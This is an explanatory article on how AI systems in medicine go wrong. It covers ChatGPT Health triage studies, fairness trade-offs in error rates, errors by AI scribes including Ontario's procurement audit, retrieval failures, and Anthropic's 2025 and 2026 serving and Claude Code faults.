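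ChatGPT Health rated emergencies too low in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). The 64 responses covered only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a typical one, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers considered this an emergency because the patient's blood gases and breathing tests pointed to approaching respiratory failure.

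After a reviewer noted that the study had few emergency cases, the researchers added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of these right. Across all six emergency conditions, it underrated the urgency in 33 of 192 responses (17%). The added cases were tested later, on January 27, possibly on an updated model. Nadkarni, who co-wrote the study, told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that the chatbot recognised textbook emergencies but had trouble where timing mattered. That fits the results, but only two of the conditions were of the difficult kind, so it's hard to know how far it generalises.

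The demographic labels had no clear effect. Among clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health rated urgency too low in 17.0% of cases with Black patients and 14.3% with White patients, and the figures for women and men happened to be the same. The estimated odds ratio for race was 1.96 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 7.53), so the data fit anything from half the odds of a dangerous error for Black patients compared with White patients to more than seven times the odds. In their reply to reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't demonstrate equity. It also doesn't contradict the result from Omar, which came from many more cases and concerned tests and referrals as well as urgency.

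The remarks from family or friends had a narrow effect through anchoring, the tendency for an early suggestion to pull a later judgment towards it. In borderline cases, the answer shifted from its baseline 13.3% of the time with a remark and 3.3% without, an odds ratio of 11.7. But only 21 of the 40 shifts, which include eight without a remark, were towards less urgent care, and only three of the 480 borderline answers fell below the acceptable range. In clear cases, dangerous errors were slightly less common with the remark (13.4% against 17.9%), a difference that could easily be chance.

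Severity and type of illness therefore mattered far more in this test than who the patient was. A hospital that audited the chatbot only by race and gender would have found no significant difference and missed the asthma cases.

Safety features can also be less reliable in some kinds of case than in others. ChatGPT Health sometimes shows a banner with a link to a suicide crisis line. The researchers tested it with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without objective data, and the banner appeared in only four of the 14 resulting vignettes. In a scenario where the patient had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results. Normal blood tests are no reason to withhold a crisis line, but it would be speculative to call this a shortcut because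 nobody outside OpenAI knows what triggers the banner.

### Objections and a retest

OpenAI objected to the method. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was a "misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company argued in Medical Economics that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and said that only a limited number of users had access while it worked on safety and reliability.

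The study's reviewers had raised similar points. One said that real patients don't write like the vignettes and aren't limited to four letters, and that if the 16 conditions barely change the answers, the 960 responses are not 960 separate tests. This is a serious problem for the emergency figure, which rests on four vignettes. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy, complete vignettes probably make the chatbot look better than it would with real patients.

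Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put these arguments to the test. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they ran the 60 vignettes on six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the demographic and anchoring variations. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer:

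| Wording | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Rated too low, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without the answer rules | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

On the same 60 vignettes without added remarks or labels, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0%, which made it about as accurate as these models. It rated one of the four emergency vignettes too low.

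In this test, the models did worse on emergencies when they could answer freely, although OpenAI's position suggests they should do better. When they answered with a letter, they scored highest on the patient-style messages, contrary to the expectation of Ramaswamy's team that everyday language would worsen results.

Much of the 50% comes from how the researchers scored the free-text answers. For the ketoacidosis vignette without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. Two language-model judges often scored this as C because the main recommendation was to be seen that day. A physician who reviewed two such answers considered them safe. That seems right for a patient who owns a meter and follows the instructions, but less so for one who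 reads only the first line and doesn't act on it.

The physician also disagreed with the original study about the asthma cases and didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible answer. If the physician is right, most of the 33 errors were not clearly errors. But the opposing answers came from three physicians who agreed closely with each other and cited published guidelines, so one reviewer's dissent isn't enough to overturn them.

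The retest can't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because it used other models. The models also generated a new answer for each format, so the advice itself may have differed, not just the scoring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues dropped an earlier claim that format, not capability, drives the failures. The 51.6% still depends heavily on which cases were chosen and how answers were scored, and is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot would fail people with emergencies.

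A psychiatric test found a lower rate of underrated emergencies but similar reasoning. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergency trials too low (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, the chatbot advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Often it noted that the person was deteriorating badly but cited the absence of a standard emergency sign, such as active suicidal intent, as a reason not to send them in immediately. The asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences was a similar case. Both studies suggest that chatbots are weakest on emergencies that lack the textbook sign, but neither included enough different cases to measure how much weaker.

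### Why error rates can't all be equal

Equalizing error rates across groups runs into an arithmetical limit whenever a condition is more common in one group than in another.

Take a group of n people in which a share p have the condition. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of true cases that the system misses, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the condition that it flags. The number of correct alerts is

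TP = (1 − FNR) × p × n

and the number of false alerts is

FP = FPR × (1 − p) × n

Rearranging PPV = TP ÷ (TP + FP) gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Substituting the two expressions above and dividing by (1 − p) × n gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova published this formula in 2017, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, during a dispute about risk scores in American courts. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false-positive rates must differ, because p is the only term on the right side of the formula that differs between them.

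Suppose an alert has a PPV of 50% and misses 20% of cases in both groups, each of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 20% |
| True cases | 100 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 160 |
| False alerts | 80 | 160 |
| People without the condition | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

A healthy person in group B is more than twice as likely to get a false alert as one in group A. The designer would need a more accurate model for group B to lower its false-positive rate to 8.9% while still catching 160 cases. That model would give only 71 false alerts in group B, and its PPV there would be 69%, so the chance that a person with an alert is ill would differ between the groups.

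The same arithmetic explains why the sepsis alert wrongly flagged a larger share of patients at Oregon than at MetroHealth. With each hospital's prevalence and PPV, the formula gives false-positive rates of 11.7% at Oregon and 4.4% at MetroHealth, close to the measured 12% and 4%.

All three measures can match if the groups have the same prevalence, or if the model never raises a false alert, because then PPV is 100% and FPR is zero in both groups. When prevalence differs only slightly, the unavoidable gap is small, so the formula does not justify a large one. The formula is also harder to apply when the records understate how common a condition is in one group, which is quite likely given the problem of unrecorded sepsis.

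### Choosing a threshold

In practice, the people running a system choose which inequality to accept when they set its threshold. Suppose a model gives each patient a well-calibrated risk r, and that a missed case does harm M while a false alert does harm F. An alert is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm it is expected to cause:

r × M > (1 − r) × F

which means alerting whenever r is above F ÷ (F + M). If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alert, the threshold is 10%.

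This calculation does not use the patient's group. If the scores are calibrated in each group and the harms are the same across groups, using one threshold for everyone minimises expected harm, even though error rates will usually differ between groups. Separate thresholds could equalise the share of cases missed, but then two patients with the same 12% risk might get different treatment because they belong to different groups.

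The argument for a single threshold assumes that a score means the same risk in every group and that errors do the same harm. If an oximeter reads too high for one group, or a group's illnesses often go unrecorded, a score of 10% may correspond to a true risk of 15% in that group. Those patients would then need a higher true risk than others to trigger an alert, and a lower threshold for them would correct the error. The harm from a false alert can also differ. An unnecessary blood test is a minor nuisance to someone already in hospital, but it costs a day's wages for someone who has to travel there.

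Some corrections achieve equality by making one group worse off without helping the other. The pedestrian detectors on average found 76% of adults and 56% of children. A developer could close that gap by randomly discarding about a quarter of the adult detections. The miss rates would then be equal, but more adults would be in danger and children would be no safer. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down and argues that many methods for enforcing fairness allow it because they measure only the gap between groups.

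If a training procedure penalises the gap between a car's error rates for detecting adults and children, it can make detection of adults worse when that is the easiest way to shrink the gap, even though no carmaker would do this deliberately. An auditor can catch this by comparing each group's error rate before and after the correction. Setting a maximum miss rate for every group would avoid the problem, because missing more adults would not bring the rate for children under the limit.

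The objection doesn't rule out every correction that makes one group worse off. A program with 600 places can admit more patients from one group only by admitting fewer from another, but the first group gains. Lowering an alert threshold for a badly served group can also be worthwhile, even though it means more false alarms for that group and more work for staff.

Better information avoids some of these trade-offs. In Li and colleagues' daytime images, the detectors missed 19% of adults and 41% of children, compared with 38% and 63% at night. They missed far fewer people in both groups by day, and the gap between the groups was slightly smaller. The day and night images came mostly from different datasets, so lighting may not fully explain these differences.

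## Errors in what a generative model is given and what it writes into the record

A generative model works from the text its software gives it. If that text is wrong or incomplete, even an excellent model can produce a wrong answer. If the answer goes into a permanent record, people and other software will treat it as fact.

Both problems affect AI scribes, which record a medical visit and draft the doctor's note. About 28% of Canadian physicians use one, according to a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). Around 40% of British GPs do, according to a University of Edinburgh review described in ICT&health's *AI-scribes missen mogelijk het verhaal van de patiënt*.

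### From the conversation to the record

An AI scribe works from an audio recording of the visit. Mara Gordon, a family doctor in New Jersey, records her visits with her phone on the desk (*I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, Gordon, 2026). The recording misses anything nobody says aloud, such as a patient pointing to where it hurts or a doctor examining a knee in silence. To adapt, an emergency physician interviewed in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) says he repeats key details back to patients, and other doctors spell out the names of drugs.

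Speech recognition software then turns the audio into a transcript and works out who said what. One doctor Glauser interviewed had a scribe that wrote "Iraq" for "Iran" and recorded a patient who had two drinks a week as abstaining from alcohol. Losing a single word can reverse the meaning. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a scribe that dropped "null" from "null demyelination", so that a patient without this kind of nerve damage appeared to have it.

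Speech recognition can also invent text. The best-known evidence is *Careless Whisper* (2024), in which Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found that about 1% of transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper model contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful in some way, such as adding violence or made-up associations. Invented text was more common when the speaker paused for longer, as people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) tend to do. The tests date from 2023, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to today's products, but it still makes sense to test them with patients who speak haltingly.

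Next, the software builds a prompt. It typically combines instructions, the transcript and a template for the type of visit, and it may add facts from the patient's record. The model may make up information that the prompt lacks. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, and some notes contained invented identities and dates.

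Two of the three scribes also documented physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. A template with a heading for examination findings may encourage this, because the model has to either fill in the section or leave it blank.

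A family doctor who built his own AI scribe told Glauser that it doesn't hallucinate when he instructs it to use only the transcript. That instruction probably helps, but the notes may still contain made-up details he hasn't noticed.

The language model then writes the note, and it can make mistakes even with a perfect transcript. It has to pick out what matters, group related remarks and identify any that the doctor later took back. Fox and colleagues found that, in one consultation, two of the scribes recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. In a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, one draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Another listed a blood test as due in one week instead of one week before the next appointment.

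The doctor is supposed to catch these errors by reviewing the draft before signing it. By then, the doctor often has to check it mainly from memory, and the Edinburgh review found reports of clinicians who didn't recognise their own AI-written notes.

Once the note is in the record, an error in it can affect the patient's later care, as in the London case in Nolan (2025), *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. The tool, Anima Health's Annie, summarised documents for a GP practice and was not a scribe, but it wrote to the same kind of record. A healthy man in his twenties had been to hospital with tonsillitis. Annie's summary falsely recorded type 2 diabetes, probable angina and a list of drugs with doses. He was then invited to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false diagnosis. According to the NHS, a member of staff had spotted the mistake and started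 correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version.

The mistaken diabetes entry could lead to worse than an unnecessary eye test. A doctor could prescribe a diabetes drug because of it, or blame new symptoms on diabetes. A risk model that reads diagnoses from the record would also use this one, and a scribe with access to the record could repeat it in the next note. A doctor who then saw diabetes in three notes might reasonably consider the diagnosis well established, although all three entries came from one mistake.

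### The Ontario audit

Ontario's government set up a list of approved AI scribes for doctors to buy from. Section 4.3 of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) reports on how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, chose them.

Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits. The vendors produced notes from them and submitted these to medical professionals, who judged whether they were accurate and complete. All 20 of the vendors that won approval had submitted notes with at least one type of error:

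| Error | Approved systems |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Missed mental health issues or key details in both tests | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The invented entries included therapy referrals, blood test orders and the statement "no masses found", none of which came up in the recordings. The last is perhaps the most worrying, because a later doctor could take it to mean that somebody had checked for masses.

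These percentages are shares of systems, so 60% of the scribes getting a drug wrong doesn't mean that 60% of their notes would. With only two recordings, one hard-to-hear drug name could have caused errors in most of the systems. The results could also understate how often the scribes make errors, because the vendors generated their notes offline. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but nobody could check whether they had run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

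Accuracy had little effect on which vendors were approved. It was worth 20 of the 530 available points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Bidders needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any one criterion, so a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy more weight, saying the current weights are appropriate.

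The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that the hallucinations had occurred in testing, not in real use, and that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments 'hallucinated' in testing* (2026). The errors did occur in testing, but the tests were meant to decide which products doctors should use, and every product in the table passed. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, answered that her own doctor had used a scribe at a recent visit, according to CJME.

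According to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, the province's ministries added that doctors must review the notes and that there are no reports of harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians who use AI scribes. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a doctor who acts on a plausible false entry may never find out that it was false. The approved scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had reviewed a note, but Supply Ontario says it will look into whether future contracts can require this.

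A better objection is that the tests date from 2024. Critics quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology and Glauser argue that the technology has improved since then and that the audit did not examine current use. They're right, and the 60% can't be taken as the state of scribes today. But more recent notes still contain failures. Fox and colleagues generated their notes in June and August 2026, most of them in August, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3%. The figure is 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the record might not have needed to invent. They don't name the three products, so readers can't tell whether any of them is on Ontario's list.

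### What doctors found at UC Davis

The Ontario tests used simulated visits, but Taylor, Jost and colleagues studied real ones in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit, and scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm if left uncorrected).

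| Error | Drafts affected | Severity 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: left out something the doctor would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination: added something nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion: got wrong, or misattributed, something that was discussed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias: wording or selection that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The doctors noticed no errors in two-thirds of the drafts, and most of the errors they found were mild or moderate. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had a serious error. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one draft with a serious error each day. Examples included instructions to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, when that was incorrect.

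Omissions were the most common error, but inventions were about twice as likely to be serious (22% versus 11%). The counts are small, so the ratio could easily differ in a larger sample. It makes sense, though, that a false instruction would often be more dangerous than a missing detail.

The true error rates could be higher because the doctors judged the drafts against their memory, and could overlook an omission if they had forgotten the same thing. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. Doctors interested in the technology may be more forgiving or more careful than average.

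The scribe's vendor had data on doctors' edits for 960 notes. The typical doctor's edits affected 9% of the words, and 14.9% of the notes went into the record exactly as the model wrote them. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, so the number of edits isn't enough to tell whether a doctor read the draft.

Notes written by people contain errors too, so AI scribes are better compared with human notes than with perfect ones. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. They also cite a comparison of eleven AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases, in which the AI notes scored lower on every measure of quality.

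### How much time scribes save

The case for accepting some errors is that scribes reduce doctors' paperwork. Crawford said that they save Ontario's doctors an average of five to seven hours a week. In a study Glauser cites, conducted at five American academic medical centers, scribes were associated with only 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of patient care. For a doctor with 40 hours of patient care a week, that comes to 80 minutes, about a quarter of the minister's lower figure.

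*Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial that compared two scribes with doctors' usual methods. Some measures of burnout improved, but both scribes made clinically significant mistakes.

The evidence that doctors feel better is more consistent. In another study that Glauser cites, burnout among 263 physicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. This is a before-and-after comparison over a short period, so novelty may explain some of the drop. Several doctors also value being able to look at the patient instead of the screen, a benefit that minutes saved don't measure. But checking a draft properly takes time, so a doctor can save more time by checking less, which raises the risk of error.

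### When the model gets the wrong documents

A scribe mainly works from one conversation. Other systems answer questions using a library of documents, such as a hospital's guidelines or a factory's maintenance manuals. Since the library is usually too large to fit in the prompt, software first searches it and adds only the best matches to the prompt, a step called retrieval.

In a common design, the software splits every document into passages of a few hundred words and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way. It then scores each passage d against the question q:

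similarity(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The score is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which usually means the texts are about the same thing. The software pastes the highest-scoring passages, perhaps the top five, into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

The formula measures whether a passage is on the right subject, not whether it is correct or current. Suppose a hospital lowers the maximum dose of a drug from 40 mg to 20 mg but leaves the old guideline in the library. The two versions differ by one number, so their scores might be 0.91 and 0.90, and the old one could easily rank first. Outdated data can do far more damage in a military target list. Deleting old versions or filtering by date would solve this problem, as long as someone keeps the dates accurate.

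If both versions reach the prompt, the model has conflicting instructions. Its output might flag the conflict, which is what a doctor would want, or it might follow one version without mentioning the other. The doctor would then see a confident answer based on a real hospital document.

The right passage can also be missing, either because nobody added it to the library or because it ranked sixth and the software retrieved only the top five. The risk grows when an answer depends on several passages. If the software finds each passage 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will find both passages 64% of the time when an answer needs two, and all of them 51% of the time when it needs three. When a passage is missing, the model may fill the gap with whatever it learned in training.

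Something like this may have happened in the London diabetes case. Annie's summary gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". That looks like placeholder text, possibly because the model never received a readable letter. Anima didn't respond to Nolan's questions, so this remains a guess.

Truncation is harder to spot because the model receives the right document, but not all of it. If a guideline gives the standard dose on page one and the lower dose for kidney disease on page four, software that cuts documents off after page three will remove the lower dose and keep the standard one. Splitting documents into passages can have the same effect if a rule and its exception end up in different passages.

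Retrieval can make answers worse overall. Kim, Sohn and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025). Eighteen medical experts assessed 800 answers that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B gave, with and without retrieval, to 200 questions, some from real patients and some in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Only 22% of the passages ranked in the top 16 were relevant. The models also selected evidence poorly. Between 41% and 43% of what they selected was relevant, and they used only 27% to 49% of the relevant evidence available. With retrieval, the factual accuracy of the answers fell by up to 6% and their completeness by up to 5%.

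Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, but even a better model can't use a passage that the search didn't find. Kim and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the search queries, which improved results by up to 12% on one set of exam questions and 8.2% on another. This suggests that much of the problem lay in the search and could be fixed without changing the model.

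### Tracing statements and counting errors

The most direct check is to link every statement in the output to its source, either a line of the transcript or a passage in a document. A statement with no source may be invented. Someone also has to read each linked source and decide whether it supports the statement, because "Takes metformin" might link to a line where the patient said "my wife takes metformin".

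Software can do part of this work. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. At that rate, the checker and clinicians would disagree on two or three statements in a summary of forty. The checker also depends on the record, so it will approve a summary that repeats a false diagnosis already listed there.

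To find omissions, a reviewer has to list the important facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, because tracing the note's statements back to their sources can't reveal a missing fact. Neither check will catch an error in the transcript itself. If the speech recognition software wrote "Iraq" by mistake, a note containing "Iraq" will match the transcript. Only the recording can reveal the error, and Gordon writes that most scribes delete recordings after a set time. With patients' consent, a hospital could keep a random sample for longer and compare each recording with its transcript and note.

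Patients can also catch errors, since they know facts such as where they come from and whether they drink. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) began after patients reported scribe errors in their medical records. But many patients never read their records, so they can't find the errors in them.

A hospital comparing scribes should count inventions and omissions separately, because they have different denominators:

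invention rate = unsupported statements ÷ all statements in the note

omission rate = missing facts ÷ all relevant facts in the conversation

Suppose two AI scribes summarize the same conversation. One writes a long note that invents four facts and omits two relevant ones, and the other writes a short note that invents none and omits six. Each makes six errors, but the doctor has to check the first note for false statements and the second for missing facts. A vendor could also lower its rate of invented facts by making notes shorter, and a combined error count might not show that omissions had increased.

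The counts also depend heavily on the standard reviewers apply. Fox and colleagues had an AI model propose 13,678 possible errors and filter out the less important ones. Two AI reviewers, one of them the same model, then tried to refute each of the 5,898 that remained. When a reviewer was given lenient instructions instead of strict ones, with the same notes and evidence, the share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had a verified failure.

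The panel probably missed real errors because its standard was strict. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 accepted findings, but also judged a set of nine rejected findings and considered all of them genuine. Those nine came from candidates the reviewers had rated important, so they aren't typical of everything the panel rejected.

Different standards may also explain why published studies disagree about omissions. Omissions made up 23.1% of errors in the audit by Fox and colleagues, but 54% to 86% in the earlier audits they compare it with. When measured as the share of notes with at least one omission, their figure was 15.4%, close to the 18% at UC Davis. Error rates from two vendors' own studies may differ only because the vendors counted differently, so a hospital that wants to compare two scribes needs to test both on the same recordings, with the same reviewers and written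 rules.

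## Errors in how a generative model is run

A generative model can be given a correct transcript and the right guideline and still produce a wrong answer because of how its provider, the company that runs it on servers, set it up. Training produces a fixed set of numbers called weights. To generate text from them, the provider must choose how precisely to store them, how to pick each word and which server handles each request. A mistake in any of these choices can change the answer even though the trained weights stay the same.

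### How a server picks each word

For each new token, the server runs the text so far through the weights and gets a score z for every token in the model's vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T)

T is the temperature. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a low one gives nearly all the probability to the most likely token. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of zero, it skips the draw and takes the most likely token.

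Before drawing a token, the software usually discards the unlikely ones. Top-k selection keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p selection keeps tokens in order from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model is writing discharge instructions, the correct dose is 5 mg, and the next token will be the number:

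| Setting | "5" | "50" | "15" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing discarded | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Temperature 2 | 68% | 18% | 14% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.95 | 94% | 6% | none |
| Temperature 0, or top-k of 1 | 100% | none | none |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of a wrong dose from 10% to 32%, with the same weights.

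Providers also share hardware among users. A server processes requests in batches because this is cheaper than running them one at a time. A load balancer decides which server gets each request. Caches store earlier calculations so that the server doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation at every turn. The software also puts a system prompt before the user's text, which is a set of standing instructions that users usually don't see.

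### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three serving faults that made some answers from its Claude models worse in August and September of that year.

One was a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version that would accept much longer inputs. These servers gave worse answers, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

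The routing was "sticky", so after a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up questions probably went there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period, and some had many. In a hospital, a fault like this could give one doctor bad answers all afternoon while barely changing the average error rate.

Another fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, chips designed by Google. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some computer code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters, which should catch a Thai greeting in a medical note but would miss a wrong digit.

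The third fault involved a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero. Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the compiler had converted some operations to 32 bits. Two steps that should have identified the same token as most likely could therefore produce different results, which caused the token to be dropped. The engineers added a workaround.

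In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which its engineers thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a fast way to find the likeliest tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

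In the dose example, losing "5" leaves only 10% of the probability, which the software scales back up to 100%. The probability of "50" rises from 0.06 to

0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.60

and that of "15" rises to 0.40. Every possible answer is now wrong, and the likeliest is ten times the correct dose. Setting the temperature to zero would make this worse, because the server would then choose "50" whenever the fault occurred. The instruction "take 50 mg" looks as normal as "take 5 mg", so this would be a silent failure.

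Most dropped tokens would do far less damage. For example, if the most likely word after "the patient" is "reports" and the software drops it, the note might read "the patient says" instead.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. The company says its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

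A 200-question test can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of the questions right, and a fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes all of those answers wrong. The expected score falls by 0.64 percentage points, but chance alone gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Detecting the drop reliably would take about 60,000 questions before the change and 60,000 after it. At the 16% rate of the worst hour, the score would fall by almost 13 points. That drop is much easier to detect, but only if somebody runs the test through the public servers during that hour.

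Real tests are about this noisy. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes running one model on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 science questions, with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and Epoch couldn't distinguish these differences from chance.

User complaints were a better signal but hard to interpret. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase to that day's load-balancing change.

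Customers learned about the problem in stages. In the incident log *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on September 9 that it had resolved two issues, one of which had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later, it added that the other issue had also affected Opus 3. An operator using Opus 3 who read the first notice would have had no reason to check the model's earlier output. Anthropic did not publish the 16% figure until September 17.

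### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another series of complaints to changes in Claude Code and two related products. The model's weights were unaffected, as was the API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude.

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Less reasoning before an answer |
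| New rule for clearing the cache | March 26 to April 10 | Loss of earlier reasoning at every turn |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, and the effort setting controls how much it writes. At high effort, Claude Code sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster, so the company made it the default. Anthropic later said this was the wrong trade-off. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Hospital staff would probably also keep the default their supplier chose.

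The cache change contained a bug. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, so the session would resume faster. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but no longer had the reasons for its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. In a clinical tool, a similar bug could erase the reasoning that had ruled out a drug because of a patient's kidney disease, and the model might then recommend that drug.

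The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so short tests could not trigger it. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers also made it hard to reproduce, as did an unrelated change to how the software displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Some staff were also using test versions of Claude Code instead of the public one. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. When engineers later had Claude models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

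The new lines in the system prompt instructed the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task required more, and to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal tests found no loss of quality, but they were too narrow to detect it. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of these, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the length limits.

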